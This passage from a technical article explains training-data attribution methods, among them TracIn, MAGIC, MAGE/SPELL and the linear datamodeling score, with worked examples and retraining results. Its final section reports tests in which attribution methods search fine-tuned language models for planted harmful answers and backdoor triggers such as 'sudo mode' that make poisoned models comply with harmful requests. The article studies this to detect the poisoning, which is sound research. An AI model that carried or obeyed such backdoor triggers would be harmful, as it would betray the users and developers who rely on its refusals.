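The fraction α affects what the coefficients represent, as with the duplicates A and A′. Suppose each example enters a subset independently with probability α. With many random subsets, A's coefficient approaches the average difference in performance between subsets that contain A and subsets that don't. A helps only when A′ is absent, which happens with probability 1 − α, so A's coefficient is 60(1 − α).

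| Method | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Datamodel, α = 10% | 54 | 54 | 30 |
| Datamodel, α = 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Datamodel, α = 90% | 6 | 6 | 30 |

As α approaches 1, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out values. At α = 50% they match the Shapley values in this example, but not in general. With ten copies of A instead of two, each copy's coefficient would be about 23 at α = 10% but only 0.1 at α = 50%, because a random half of the data almost always includes another copy.

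Ilyas and colleagues saw something similar with real images. For one test photograph, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates in the training data that the datamodel fitted on 50% subsets did not. They suggest that smaller subsets reveal relationships driven by larger groups of examples. The right α therefore depends on how much data the user is considering removing. A large α suits questions about small deletions from the full set, though the effects are then smaller and harder to measure.

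Each model in the regression was trained separately from its own random start, so the coefficients describe the average result of a training recipe, not any single model.

### TracIn: adding up what each step did

A record of the small parameter changes at each training step contains a lot of information about how individual examples affected the model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this record in a method called TracIn. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that most attribution methods define influence by comparison with a hypothetical, different training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks the model as it trains.

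In the ideal version, each step uses a single example, and that example gets credit for the change in the measurement during the step. A step of size ηₜ on example i moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇Lᵢ(θₜ), which changes the measurement by approximately

−ηₜ ∇φ(θₜ) · ∇Lᵢ(θₜ).

The TracIn score of example i is the sum of these changes over all the steps that used it. When φ is the loss on a query, the score is negative if the two gradients point the same way, because training on the example then lowers the query's loss. (Pruthi and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

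Real training uses batches of many examples, and saving the parameters at every step would take too much space. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives the practical formula, which divides by the batch size b and adds up the gradient products only at a set C of saved checkpoints:

−(1/b) Σₜ∈C ηₜ ∇φ(θₜ) · ∇Lᵢ(θₜ).

This method is one of the simplest forms of attribution because it needs only one gradient per example at each checkpoint, with no Hessian or retraining. Pruthi and colleagues reduce the computation further by using only the gradients of selected layers.

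#### A run of two steps

A run with two steps shows what TracIn leaves out. The model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0. The loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x, and the step size is 0.5. Training uses x = 2 and then x = 4:

- Step 1: θ = 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 2) = 1.
- Step 2: θ = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5.

Let the measurement be the final θ. TracIn credits x = 2 with the movement from 0 to 1 and x = 4 with the movement from 1 to 2.5, so their scores are 1 and 1.5.

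To find the exact influence, put the data weights back in. The first step gives θ = w₁, and the second gives

f(w) = w₁ + 2w₂ − 0.5w₁w₂.

At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the derivatives are 0.5 for x = 2 and 1.5 for x = 4. TracIn gives the correct value for x = 4 but doubles the effect of x = 2. The second step moves θ halfway to 4, so it halves any difference the first step made. Without x = 2, the run would have ended at 2, which is 0.5 lower. Ten more steps like the second would shrink the effect of x = 2 about a thousandfold further, but its TracIn score would still be 1.

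One advantage of TracIn's scores is that they add up to 2.5, the whole distance that θ moved. The exact influences add up to only 2 because of the interaction term −0.5w₁w₂. Deleting both examples leaves θ at 0, a fall of 2.5, so adding the exact influences underestimates the effect of deleting the pair.

### In-Run Data Shapley

In-Run Data Shapley also divides up the change during one training run. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduced it because retraining to get Shapley values takes a lot of computation and gives unstable results that don't describe any specific trained model.

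At each training step, the method divides credit among the examples in the batch. V(S) is now the reduction in the query's loss that the step would have produced using only the examples in S, starting from the parameters the real run had reached. The method computes a Shapley value for each example in the step and adds up the values over the run. Because Shapley values satisfy efficiency, the totals add up to the whole reduction in loss.

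If the steps are small, the improvement from a batch is close to the sum of the improvements from its examples, so each example's Shapley value is close to its TracIn term. Each batch in the two-step run has only one example, which gets all the credit for its step.

| Method | x = 2 | x = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| TracIn | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
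| Shapley value with retraining | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

In-Run Data Shapley starts each step from the run's actual parameters, so it also ignores how later steps change an earlier example's effect. Its values are a reasonable way to divide the run's progress among the examples, but a poor estimate of what would happen if the model were trained without one of them.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method also needs its queries, the validation data, throughout training, so it can't explain a surprising answer first noticed a month after the model's release unless the developer repeats the run.

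### Unrolling the training run

Calculating the exact influence requires following each example's effect through all the later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for plain gradient descent, which goes back to work by Satoshi Hara and colleagues in 2019. For an example used at step s of a run with T steps, numbered from 0, the influence on the final measurement is

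−ηₛ ∇φ(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇Lᵢ(θₛ).

Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step t. Each factor I − ηₜHₜ describes how one later step changes a small difference in the parameters. In the two-step run H is 1, so the second step contributes a factor of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the formula gives −0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 for x = 2. TracIn leaves out these factors and uses the query's gradient at step s instead of at the end of training.

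The formula also shows how unrolling relates to ordinary influence functions. Suppose training has settled near a minimum, so that H and the example's gradient stay the same from step to step, and each step uses all the data. The example's contributions from all the steps then add up to

−∇φᵀ η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] ∇Lᵢ.

If η is small enough and H has an inverse, η times the series in brackets equals H⁻¹, which gives the usual influence function. LiSSA computes H⁻¹∇φ with the same series. Unrolling doesn't require convergence, so it still works when training stops early or the curvature changes.

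*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, one compromise between the two. Ilyas and Engstrom describe such methods as using the same recursive formula as exact unrolling but approximating the result. Approximation can save a lot of computation. For instance, if the curvature stays roughly constant over k steps, k different factors can be replaced by (I − ηH)ᵏ, which requires only one estimate of H. The accuracy of the result then depends on how close to constant the curvature was.

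The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and use them to set a separate step size for each parameter. An example's gradient therefore affects later steps directly, as well as through the parameters it changed. Its square also affects the step size, so removing the example no longer amounts to a simple shift in the parameters.

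Deng and colleagues handle this by following a small change in the gradient through the parameters and both running averages together. Their method, AdamW-influence, needs backward steps in proportion to the length of the run, as the version for plain gradient descent does, but it ranks examples more accurately than that version when the model was trained with AdamW. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) explains that the original In-Run Data Shapley was also built for plain gradient descent and doesn't carry over directly to Adam.

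### MAGIC: differentiating through every step

A metagradient is a gradient taken through the whole training run, with respect to a choice made before training, such as a step size or the network's starting parameters. When that choice is the list of data weights w, the metagradient is exactly the influence function, ∂f/∂w. Ilyas and Engstrom's method MAGIC uses this to attribute a particular model's behaviour. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the training data by following the metagradient.

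Let sₜ be the complete state of training at step t. For plain gradient descent this is just the parameters, and for Adam it includes the running averages as well. Each step computes sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w), where hₜ is the update rule with that step's batch. The chain rule then gives

∂f/∂w = Σₜ (∂φ/∂sₜ₊₁)(∂hₜ/∂w).

Each term is the effect of the weights on one step, multiplied by the effect of that step's result on the final measurement. The second of these factors comes from working backwards:

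∂φ/∂sₜ = (∂φ/∂sₜ₊₁)(∂hₜ/∂sₜ).

In the two-step run, the backward pass starts with ∂φ/∂s₂ = 1. Raising the weight of x = 4 changes the second step's result at a rate of 1.5, so its influence is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Going back through the second step multiplies the derivative by 0.5, which gives ∂φ/∂s₁ = 0.5. Raising the weight of x = 2 changes the first step's result at a rate of 1, so its influence is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Ordinary automatic differentiation can handle one step at a time, so there is no need to form a Hessian.

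#### Storing a run with REPLAY

The backward pass needs the states in reverse order. For a billion-parameter model trained with Adam, each state contains three numbers per parameter and takes up about 12 gigabytes. Saving every state in a run of 10,000 steps would require 120 terabytes.

Engstrom and colleagues developed the REPLAY algorithm for this problem. It saves only a few states and recomputes the others. Training must be deterministic, so that restarting from a saved state always reproduces the same steps.

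The algorithm divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment and saves k states within it. It keeps dividing until it has k consecutive states in memory, takes the backward pass through them, deletes them, and rebuilds the states before them. For a run of T steps, this requires storing roughly k logₖT states and running 1 + logₖT times as many steps as ordinary training. With k = 10 and T = 10,000, it stores about 40 states instead of 10,000 and runs five times as many steps. A larger k requires more storage but less recomputation.

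#### The smoothness condition

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same when the weights change a little. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients of standard training routines are often infinite or otherwise unhelpful. The product of factors in the unrolled formula can cause this. If a typical later step doubled a small difference instead of halving it, 20 such steps would multiply the effect of an early example by about a million.

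The relevant condition is smoothness. The function f is β-smooth at w if, for every other list of weights w′,

‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖.

A small β means the gradient changes slowly. Ilyas and Engstrom put the requirement more intuitively, saying that raising an example's weight by 2ε should change the measurement by about twice as much as raising it by ε.

Checking the inequality for every possible w′ is impossible, so Engstrom and colleagues test one direction v with three training runs. For a small h, they compare the change in f from w to w + hv with the change from w + hv to w + 2hv. If the two changes are close, training is smooth in that direction. They also use a version that doesn't depend on the choice of measurement, which compares the two changes in each model parameter and checks how often their signs match.

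They then searched for changes to the training routine that improved this score. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the score improved when they made the network wider, scaled down its final output, and placed batch normalisation (a layer that rescales its inputs) before each nonlinear layer instead of after it. The smoothest routines came close to the best accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the attributed part begins often suffice, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of data from those steps.

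MAGIC's requirements seriously limit its use for explaining models that already exist. It needs the complete recipe for a training run that it can reproduce exactly, and the run has to be smooth. A developer can plan for this before training, but an outsider with only the finished parameters can't use the method.

#### From the derivative to a prediction

MAGIC predicts the effect of any change in the data by adding up the influences:

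f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1),

where 1 stands for the list of weights all equal to 1. The metagradient is exact, but this prediction still treats f as linear, so it misses interactions like the one in the two-step run. MAGIC is very accurate when the deleted share of the data is small, and less so as the share grows.

One metagradient covers every training example and every possible deletion, but only for one query. Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation it needs at three to five times that of the original training. For a single query on CIFAR-10, they found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. But TRAK and EK-FAC reuse most of their computation across queries, while MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each one. A thousand queries would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The 60,000 queries in the CIFAR-10 datamodels would take the equivalent of at least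 180,000 runs, saving little or no computation compared with training 300,000 models on half the data.

### Sharing backward passes among queries

MAGE and SPELL, two methods from September 2026, reduce this computation by combining queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) arranges the influences in a matrix Y with one row for each query and one column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row at a time, starting the backward pass from the gradient of one query's measurement with respect to the final parameters.

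Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass can start from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients, and it produces the same weighted sum of their rows. To recover the individual rows, the methods estimate each one by its projection onto the combinations measured so far, which is the mixture of those combinations closest to the row.

Calculating a projection requires the dot product of each unknown row with the measured combination u. A single forward pass through training computes how the final parameters would change if the data weights moved in the direction u. Multiplying this change by each query's gradient gives that query's dot product. The methods therefore need one backward and one forward pass per combination, regardless of the number of queries.

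To illustrate the whole procedure with the two-step run, suppose one query measures θ and another measures θ². Their gradients at θ = 2.5 are 1 and 5, respectively.

1. Start the backward pass from the sum of the gradients, 6. It returns u = (3, 9), which is 6 times the influences (0.5, 1.5).
2. Changing the data weights in the direction u moves the final θ at a rate of 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 9 = 15. Multiplying by the gradients gives dot products of 15 and 75.
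3. The squared length of u is 9 + 81 = 90, so the projections are (15/90)u = (0.5, 1.5) and (75/90)u = (2.5, 7.5).

One backward pass recovers both rows exactly because the model has a single parameter, which makes every row a multiple of the same row. In a real network the rows point in many directions, so a few combinations of them recover only part of each row.

The choice of combinations therefore matters, and MAGE and SPELL choose them for different purposes. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error over the matrix. The best combinations for this depend on Y, which is unknown, so MAGE instead uses the dot products between the queries' gradients, which are available as soon as training ends. It uses the leading eigenvectors of the table of dot products, which are the combinations that capture the most variation among the gradients.

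The total squared error gives most weight to queries with large influences. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Chen and colleagues found that row lengths varied by more than eight orders of magnitude and the largest quarter of the rows accounted for over 99% of the total squared length. So MAGE can reconstruct the matrix almost perfectly while getting half of the queries badly wrong.

SPELL gives each query equal weight, which suits the linear datamodeling score because that score is an average over queries. Ideally, it would divide each row by its length before choosing combinations. The lengths are also unknown, so SPELL follows MAGE for at least the first ten rounds and then estimates each length from the recovered part of the row. It sets a minimum on these estimates because a query with a badly underestimated length could otherwise dominate the next combination. After each round, it removes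 the part of the gradients that it has already measured.

With a small number of passes, both methods are much less accurate than MAGIC. SPELL is better for users who want a usable answer for every query, and MAGE for those who mainly care about the largest effects. Users can tell in advance how much the choice matters from the lengths of the queries' gradients, which take very little computation. In both settings that Chen and colleagues tested, ranking the queries by gradient length gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by row length.

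## Tests against retraining: do the scores predict what happens?

MAGIC's derivative is exact, but only retraining can show how well it predicts the effect of deleting training data. In early retraining tests on neural networks, attribution scores predicted the results poorly. In recent tests, they have predicted the results very well for short training runs but much worse for a long one.

### The linear datamodeling score

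Deleting one example from a large training set often changes the model too little to measure, so most tests now delete many examples at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) summarises such a test for one query. Chen and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each containing the same share of the examples, such as 1%.
2. Predict the effect of removing each subset S by adding up its examples' influence scores and reversing the sign: Δ̂(S) = −Σᵢ∈S ∂f/∂wᵢ.
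3. Retrain without each subset and record the real change in the measurement, Δ(S).
4. Rank the M predictions, rank the M real changes, and correlate the two sets of ranks.

If dⱼ is the difference between subset j's two ranks and there are no ties, the result is

LDS = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / (M(M² − 1)).

A score of 1 means the two orders match, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 is what guessing would give on average. Researchers usually report the average score over many queries.

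The model that predicts the mean of {1, 2, 9} shows what the score leaves out. Take the three possible deletions as the subsets, and let the measurement be the prediction itself:

| Number removed | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| 9 | −1.67 | −2.50 |

The predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is 1, even though each is a third too small. A method that swapped the first two would score 0.5. A high LDS is enough for choosing which of several deletions would hurt least, but a developer who wants to know how much a deletion will hurt also needs to compare the predicted sizes with the actual ones.

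### Noise between runs

Even a perfect method can get a low LDS if retraining on the same data gives different results each time. Suppose a method predicts exactly how each deletion changes the average result of a training recipe, and the noise between runs has three times the variance of those effects. Its predictions will correlate with the results of single retrained models at only √(1/(1 + 3)) = 0.5. Training 12 models on each subset and averaging their results would raise this ceiling to about 0.89, but would take 12 times the computation.

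A low score is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers also know how much the results vary when they retrain on the same data.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by fixing the initial weights and the data order. This raises the ceiling to 1, but the test then applies to one particular model rather than to the training recipe.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose deleting some data raises the loss on a query by 0.3 in a run with one random start and lowers it by 0.1 in a run with another. If those are the only two possible starts, the effect on the recipe is an average rise of 0.1. This average can be calculated from the effects on the two runs, but those effects can't be recovered from the average alone. For this reason, Ilyas and Engstrom regard attribution for a single model as the harder problem.

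Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict the whole distribution of results, not just the average, and they checked their predictions by retraining many times. For a small network trained on data about concrete, their predictions for a reduced training set were closer to the retrained models than the original models were, in both average and overall distribution. They also picked out handwritten digits whose removal they predicted would change the spread of the results a lot but the average only a little, and retraining confirmed this.

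### The early failures

Before the LDS came into use, researchers mostly tested influence functions by deleting examples one at a time. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with Iris, a tiny data set of flower measurements, and a network small enough that they could invert its Hessian exactly. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and took the most influential sixth of the training examples. For each of these examples, they retrained without it by continuing from the trained parameters for another 7,500 steps.

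The rank correlation between the estimates and the real effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered it. Retraining didn't use a new random start, and the estimates used the exact H⁻¹, so neither a different start nor a poor approximation of the inverse explains these failures. Basu and colleagues attribute them partly to the sharper curvature of deeper networks, which makes a linear estimate of the change less accurate.

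They also found that the retraining results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, were noisy, which makes the correlations there hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reviewed these experiments and the metrics and procedures used to validate influence functions, starting with models that meet the convexity assumption.

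Bae and colleagues disputed the diagnosis, arguing that the formula describes a small adjustment to the trained model rather than retraining. In most of the networks they studied, the approximation errors were at least ten times smaller than the gap between the adjustment and retraining. They proposed judging the estimates against the adjustment, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) takes the same view for language models.

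This is a sensible way to check whether the code computes what it should. But if Bae and colleagues are right, a more accurate H⁻¹ won't improve predictions of retraining much, because those predictions need a method that follows the actual training run.

### Near-perfect predictions from MAGIC

MAGIC is such a method, and its test results are far better. Ilyas and Engstrom first tested it on ResNet-9, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, by removing random sets of 1% of the training photographs. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.96, while TRAK and EK-FAC, two existing methods, reached about 0.25.

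They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on three collections of instructions and answers. They trained only a small set of added parameters and measured the loss on questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

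Some of the gap may arise because the test measures the effect on one model with its randomness fixed, while TRAK averages over several trained models, which is reasonable for estimating the average effect across training runs of the same recipe. This mismatch probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since older methods had also correlated only moderately with retraining in tests that measured the average effect.

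Chen and colleagues, whose team includes Ilyas, measured MAGIC again with 300 retrained models at each removal fraction:

| Training run | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The image results get worse as more data is removed, as expected from a linear prediction, and Ilyas and Engstrom saw the same decline when they removed up to 20%. The fine-tuned model's results don't decline between 1% and 5%. That model started from a shared checkpoint and learned from only 2,048 passages, so its training was probably much closer to linear.

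These scores are for MAGIC with a separate backward pass for every query. When Chen and colleagues used SPELL to cover 500 queries with 100 passes, the LDS with 1% removed fell by about half, to 0.45 for the image network and 0.55 for the language model.

### Training a language model from scratch

Language models are trained on most of their data during pretraining, which is much longer than fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested whether MAGIC works for pretraining. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic, and scored each block of 512 tokens.

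The arithmetic data came in four families. Worked examples gave a problem and its intermediate steps, verbal procedures described the steps in sentences, code traces gave them as a short program, and primitive facts were isolated calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176. The training data included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding and then multiplying. All 200 test problems were of the missing kind, such as (45 + 7) × 3. The larger model learned to solve all 200, and models trained without arithmetic solved none.

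#### The full run

Attribution through the whole training run failed. In the 86-million-parameter model, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, while standard 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. As a result, almost 45% of the blocks had no finite score.

Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the gradient during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each test used just 12 retrained models, so neither result is distinguishable from zero, and the tests could easily have missed a moderate correlation. This repair didn't work, but because capping means the scores are no longer the exact derivative, the experiment doesn't show how well the exact derivative would have predicted retraining.

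Making training smoother might have avoided the overflow, but the stronger damping they tried in the optimiser stopped the model from learning any arithmetic. They found no setting where the model learned arithmetic and the scores stayed stable for the full run.

#### Short windows

They instead started from a saved checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps on new blocks, and attributed only those steps. They did this at four points in the training of the 152-million-parameter model, retraining each 100-step window 48 times with 1% of its blocks removed. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the other, which began when the model could solve only 17 of the 200 problems.

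A much simpler method, multiplying each block's gradient at the starting checkpoint by the query's gradient, reached only 0.21 and 0.13 on two of these windows. In the smaller model, it ranked arithmetic among the most helpful data and web text among the most harmful, a result plausible enough that it would have been easy to believe without retraining.

The windows have to be short. With 256 blocks per step, the 86-million-parameter model gave scores of 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Small batches also gave low scores, but Lee and colleagues didn't vary batch size and window length independently enough to say which matters more.

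The windows also differed from the original run in using larger batches and a constant step size, and none of them contained the jump in accuracy. They show which blocks affected the loss during a brief continuation, but the model mostly gained its ability to solve the problems later.

#### What carries over to another run

Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between training runs about which blocks mattered, so a developer could not rely on one run's rankings to plan the next model. When they trained on identical blocks but changed the batch size, the optimiser or its damping, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different random seeds agreed no better.

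Averaging scores over many runs could in principle recover what the runs have in common. If two runs' scores correlate at 0.05, and everything they share is the effect of the recipe, the average score needs about 19 runs to correlate with that effect at 0.7. Scores can therefore have a near-perfect LDS for one model and be almost useless for the next.

Patterns across whole families were much more stable. Lee and colleagues looked at the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful, and compared each family's share of those blocks with its share of the data. They also removed each family in turn and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, with three seeds:

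| Family | Share among most helpful, relative to chance | Share among most harmful, relative to chance | Problems solved without it (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |

Removing the same number of random blocks left the model solving 148 problems.

Worked examples and primitive facts are overrepresented among both the highest and lowest scores, so the scores show which data the model is sensitive to, but not whether a family helps overall. The families' order matches the order of damage from deleting them, which is encouraging. But four families would match by chance one time in 24, and much of the worked examples' importance may come from sharing the test's format.

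### Where the error comes from

Deng and colleagues studied why methods that follow the training run lose accuracy. Their retraining test is narrower than the LDS. It drops an example from a single training step, repeats the rest of the run unchanged, and compares the real and estimated effects on the final loss. They divide the error into three levels:

- Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that the developer used, for instance a different optimiser.
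- Algorithm error comes from approximations such as treating the effect of a deletion as linear.
- System error comes from rounding and from small unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out a calculation. It affects the retrained models too, and it was small.

The largest configuration error came from using formulas for plain gradient descent on models trained with AdamW. Matching the formula to the optimiser improved the rank correlation in every setting:

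| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Same | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters at least as much as the correction. In the first row, the correction raises the correlation several-fold but leaves it too low to be of much use.

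When the formula used the right optimiser, most of the remaining error came from the linear estimate of how the parameters change. Each step adds a little error, larger steps add more, and the errors build up over the run. For batches used in the last few steps, the estimates ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the same accumulating error explains their poor full-run results, although Deng and colleagues didn't analyse MAGIC, which has no optimiser mismatch.

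Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal that needs no retraining. It sums the estimated error at each step, which grows with the learning rate and with the square of the example's estimated effect on the parameters. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the signal's rank correlation with the true error size was 0.83 to 0.89. A user could discard the scores it flags, although nobody has yet shown that it works as well in language models.

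They advise matching the formula to the optimiser and not estimating effects too many steps ahead. When choosing data during training, a developer can score each candidate by its estimated effect on the validation loss K steps later. With a larger K, the estimate captures more of the consequences but accumulates more error. On handwritten digits, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³, and 25, the largest they tried, at 10⁻⁴. In four settings, choosing data this way with a small or moderate K did at least as well as scoring everything over a complete run and then retraining on the best examples.

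### Random removals and deliberate ones

Almost all the LDS results above concern small random deletions, while developers usually want to delete something in particular, which can have a very different effect. In the earlier case of example A and its exact copy A′, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both causes a 60-point drop. If each example has a 1% chance of removal, both copies are removed together in about one of every 10,000 subsets. A test with 300 retrained models would probably not include such a subset, so a method that gave both copies a score of zero could still get an excellent LDS.

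The effects of deliberate removals can sometimes be predicted. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data for simple classifiers, sometimes at random and sometimes as clusters of similar examples. Their rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in both cases, but this may not hold for deep networks.

The safest test is to retrain with the change the developer intends to make. For example, a developer who plans to drop the lowest-scoring tenth of a corpus can retrain without that tenth and compare the result with retraining after a random deletion of the same size. They learn more from this comparison than from a high LDS at 1%.

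For the largest language models, even one such comparison may need too much computation, and the hundreds of runs needed for a precise LDS are infeasible. The largest model in these tests had about two billion parameters, and the researchers only fine-tuned it. Short windows reduce the computation, but they don't show how the effects of a block used early in pretraining survive the hundreds of thousands of steps that may follow.

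## Debugging tests with a known answer: mislabelled, poisoned and inserted examples

Tests with planted examples don't require retraining hundreds of models, because researchers already know which examples an attribution method should rank first. They resemble debugging, where a developer starts from a model's wrong answer and looks for the training data that caused it.

### A debugging session

Koh and Liang ran part of such a session in 2017 on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients. Their model, a logistic regression with 127 features, predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had. The model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test set.

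A developer who knew nothing of the deletion could work through these steps:

1. Choose a wrong prediction. Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child at random and used the loss on that child as the measurement.
2. Rank the training examples by the size of their influence. The four children came first, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.
3. Inspect the top of the list. The three children who had returned to hospital raised the loss, and the one who hadn't lowered it. A further calculation, which estimates the effect of changing each feature, showed that the feature marking a patient as a child contributed heavily.
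4. Repair the data.
5. Retrain, then check the original error and the model's other predictions.

Reading the model's coefficients would have been less helpful, since 14 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child.

Koh and Liang stopped after the inspection. The repair is less obvious than it looks from the ranking, because all four records were correct and the problem was that 20 others were missing. Deleting the three records that looked harmful would leave the model with only one child to learn from. Attribution can rank only the examples in the data, so missing examples show up indirectly, as a few remaining examples with far too much influence.

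### Mislabelled examples

To look for wrong labels without starting from a wrong prediction, researchers use self-influence, the effect of an example's weight on its own loss:

−∇Lᵢ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ̂).

More weight on an example improves the model's fit to it, so this number is normally negative, and researchers rank examples by its size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains why mislabelled examples rank high. If an example is the only one of its kind, no other example helps lower its loss, so its own weight has a large effect. Correctly labelled cat photographs, for example, don't help the model fit a cat photograph labelled "dog". In the toy pool {1, 2, 9}, the sizes are 6, 2.7 and 16.7, so the 9 ranks first.

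Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repeats, checking in this order repaired the data faster than checking in order of highest training loss or at random.

Random flips suit the method unusually well because each error is isolated. People who misunderstand a labelling instruction repeat the same mistake, which makes each one harder to detect. Suppose the 9 in the toy pool is an error and occurs twice. The mean rises to 5.25, the self-influence of each 9 falls to 7.0, and that of the correct 1 rises to 9.0, so a reviewer would now check the 1 first.

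Correct but unusual examples also rank high, so deleting the top-ranked examples without checking them could remove a small group of people from the data. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found that, in web text collected for training translation systems, examples with low self-influence were cleaner but not always useful, as some were very short. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend using self-influence to decide which labels people should audit first. This is sensible because a person can often make the distinction between a wrong label and an unusual example that the score misses.

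### Harmful and poisoned examples in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did badly in tests with planted examples. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters. They compared three gradient-based methods (LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and the plain product of two gradients) with a baseline, representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on the query with those on each training example.

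In each of three tests, the method had to find the training examples that matched a query. The first test mixed 20 harmful answers with harmless ones and used another harmful answer as the query. The second used exercises in several classes, and a match was an example from the query's class. The third used backdoors, which are trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a poisoned model comply with harmful requests, and a match was an example with the query's trigger.

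The table gives the share of queries for which the top-ranked example was of the expected kind, for Llama 2.

| Test | Best gradient method | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful answers among 40 examples | 95% | 98% |
| 20 harmful answers among 250 examples | 7% | 98% |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 33% | 89% |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 99% | 100% |
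| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 73% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 43% | 100% |

Picking at random from the 250 examples would succeed 8% of the time, so the gradient methods gave no useful signal there. The 20 harmful answers mattered as a group, because fine-tuning on that mixture raised the share of harmful responses from 0.24% to 90%.

Representation similarity looks weaker if the goal is to remove all the harmful examples. With Llama 2, only about half of the 20 examples it ranked highest were harmful, and with Mistral only 16% were.

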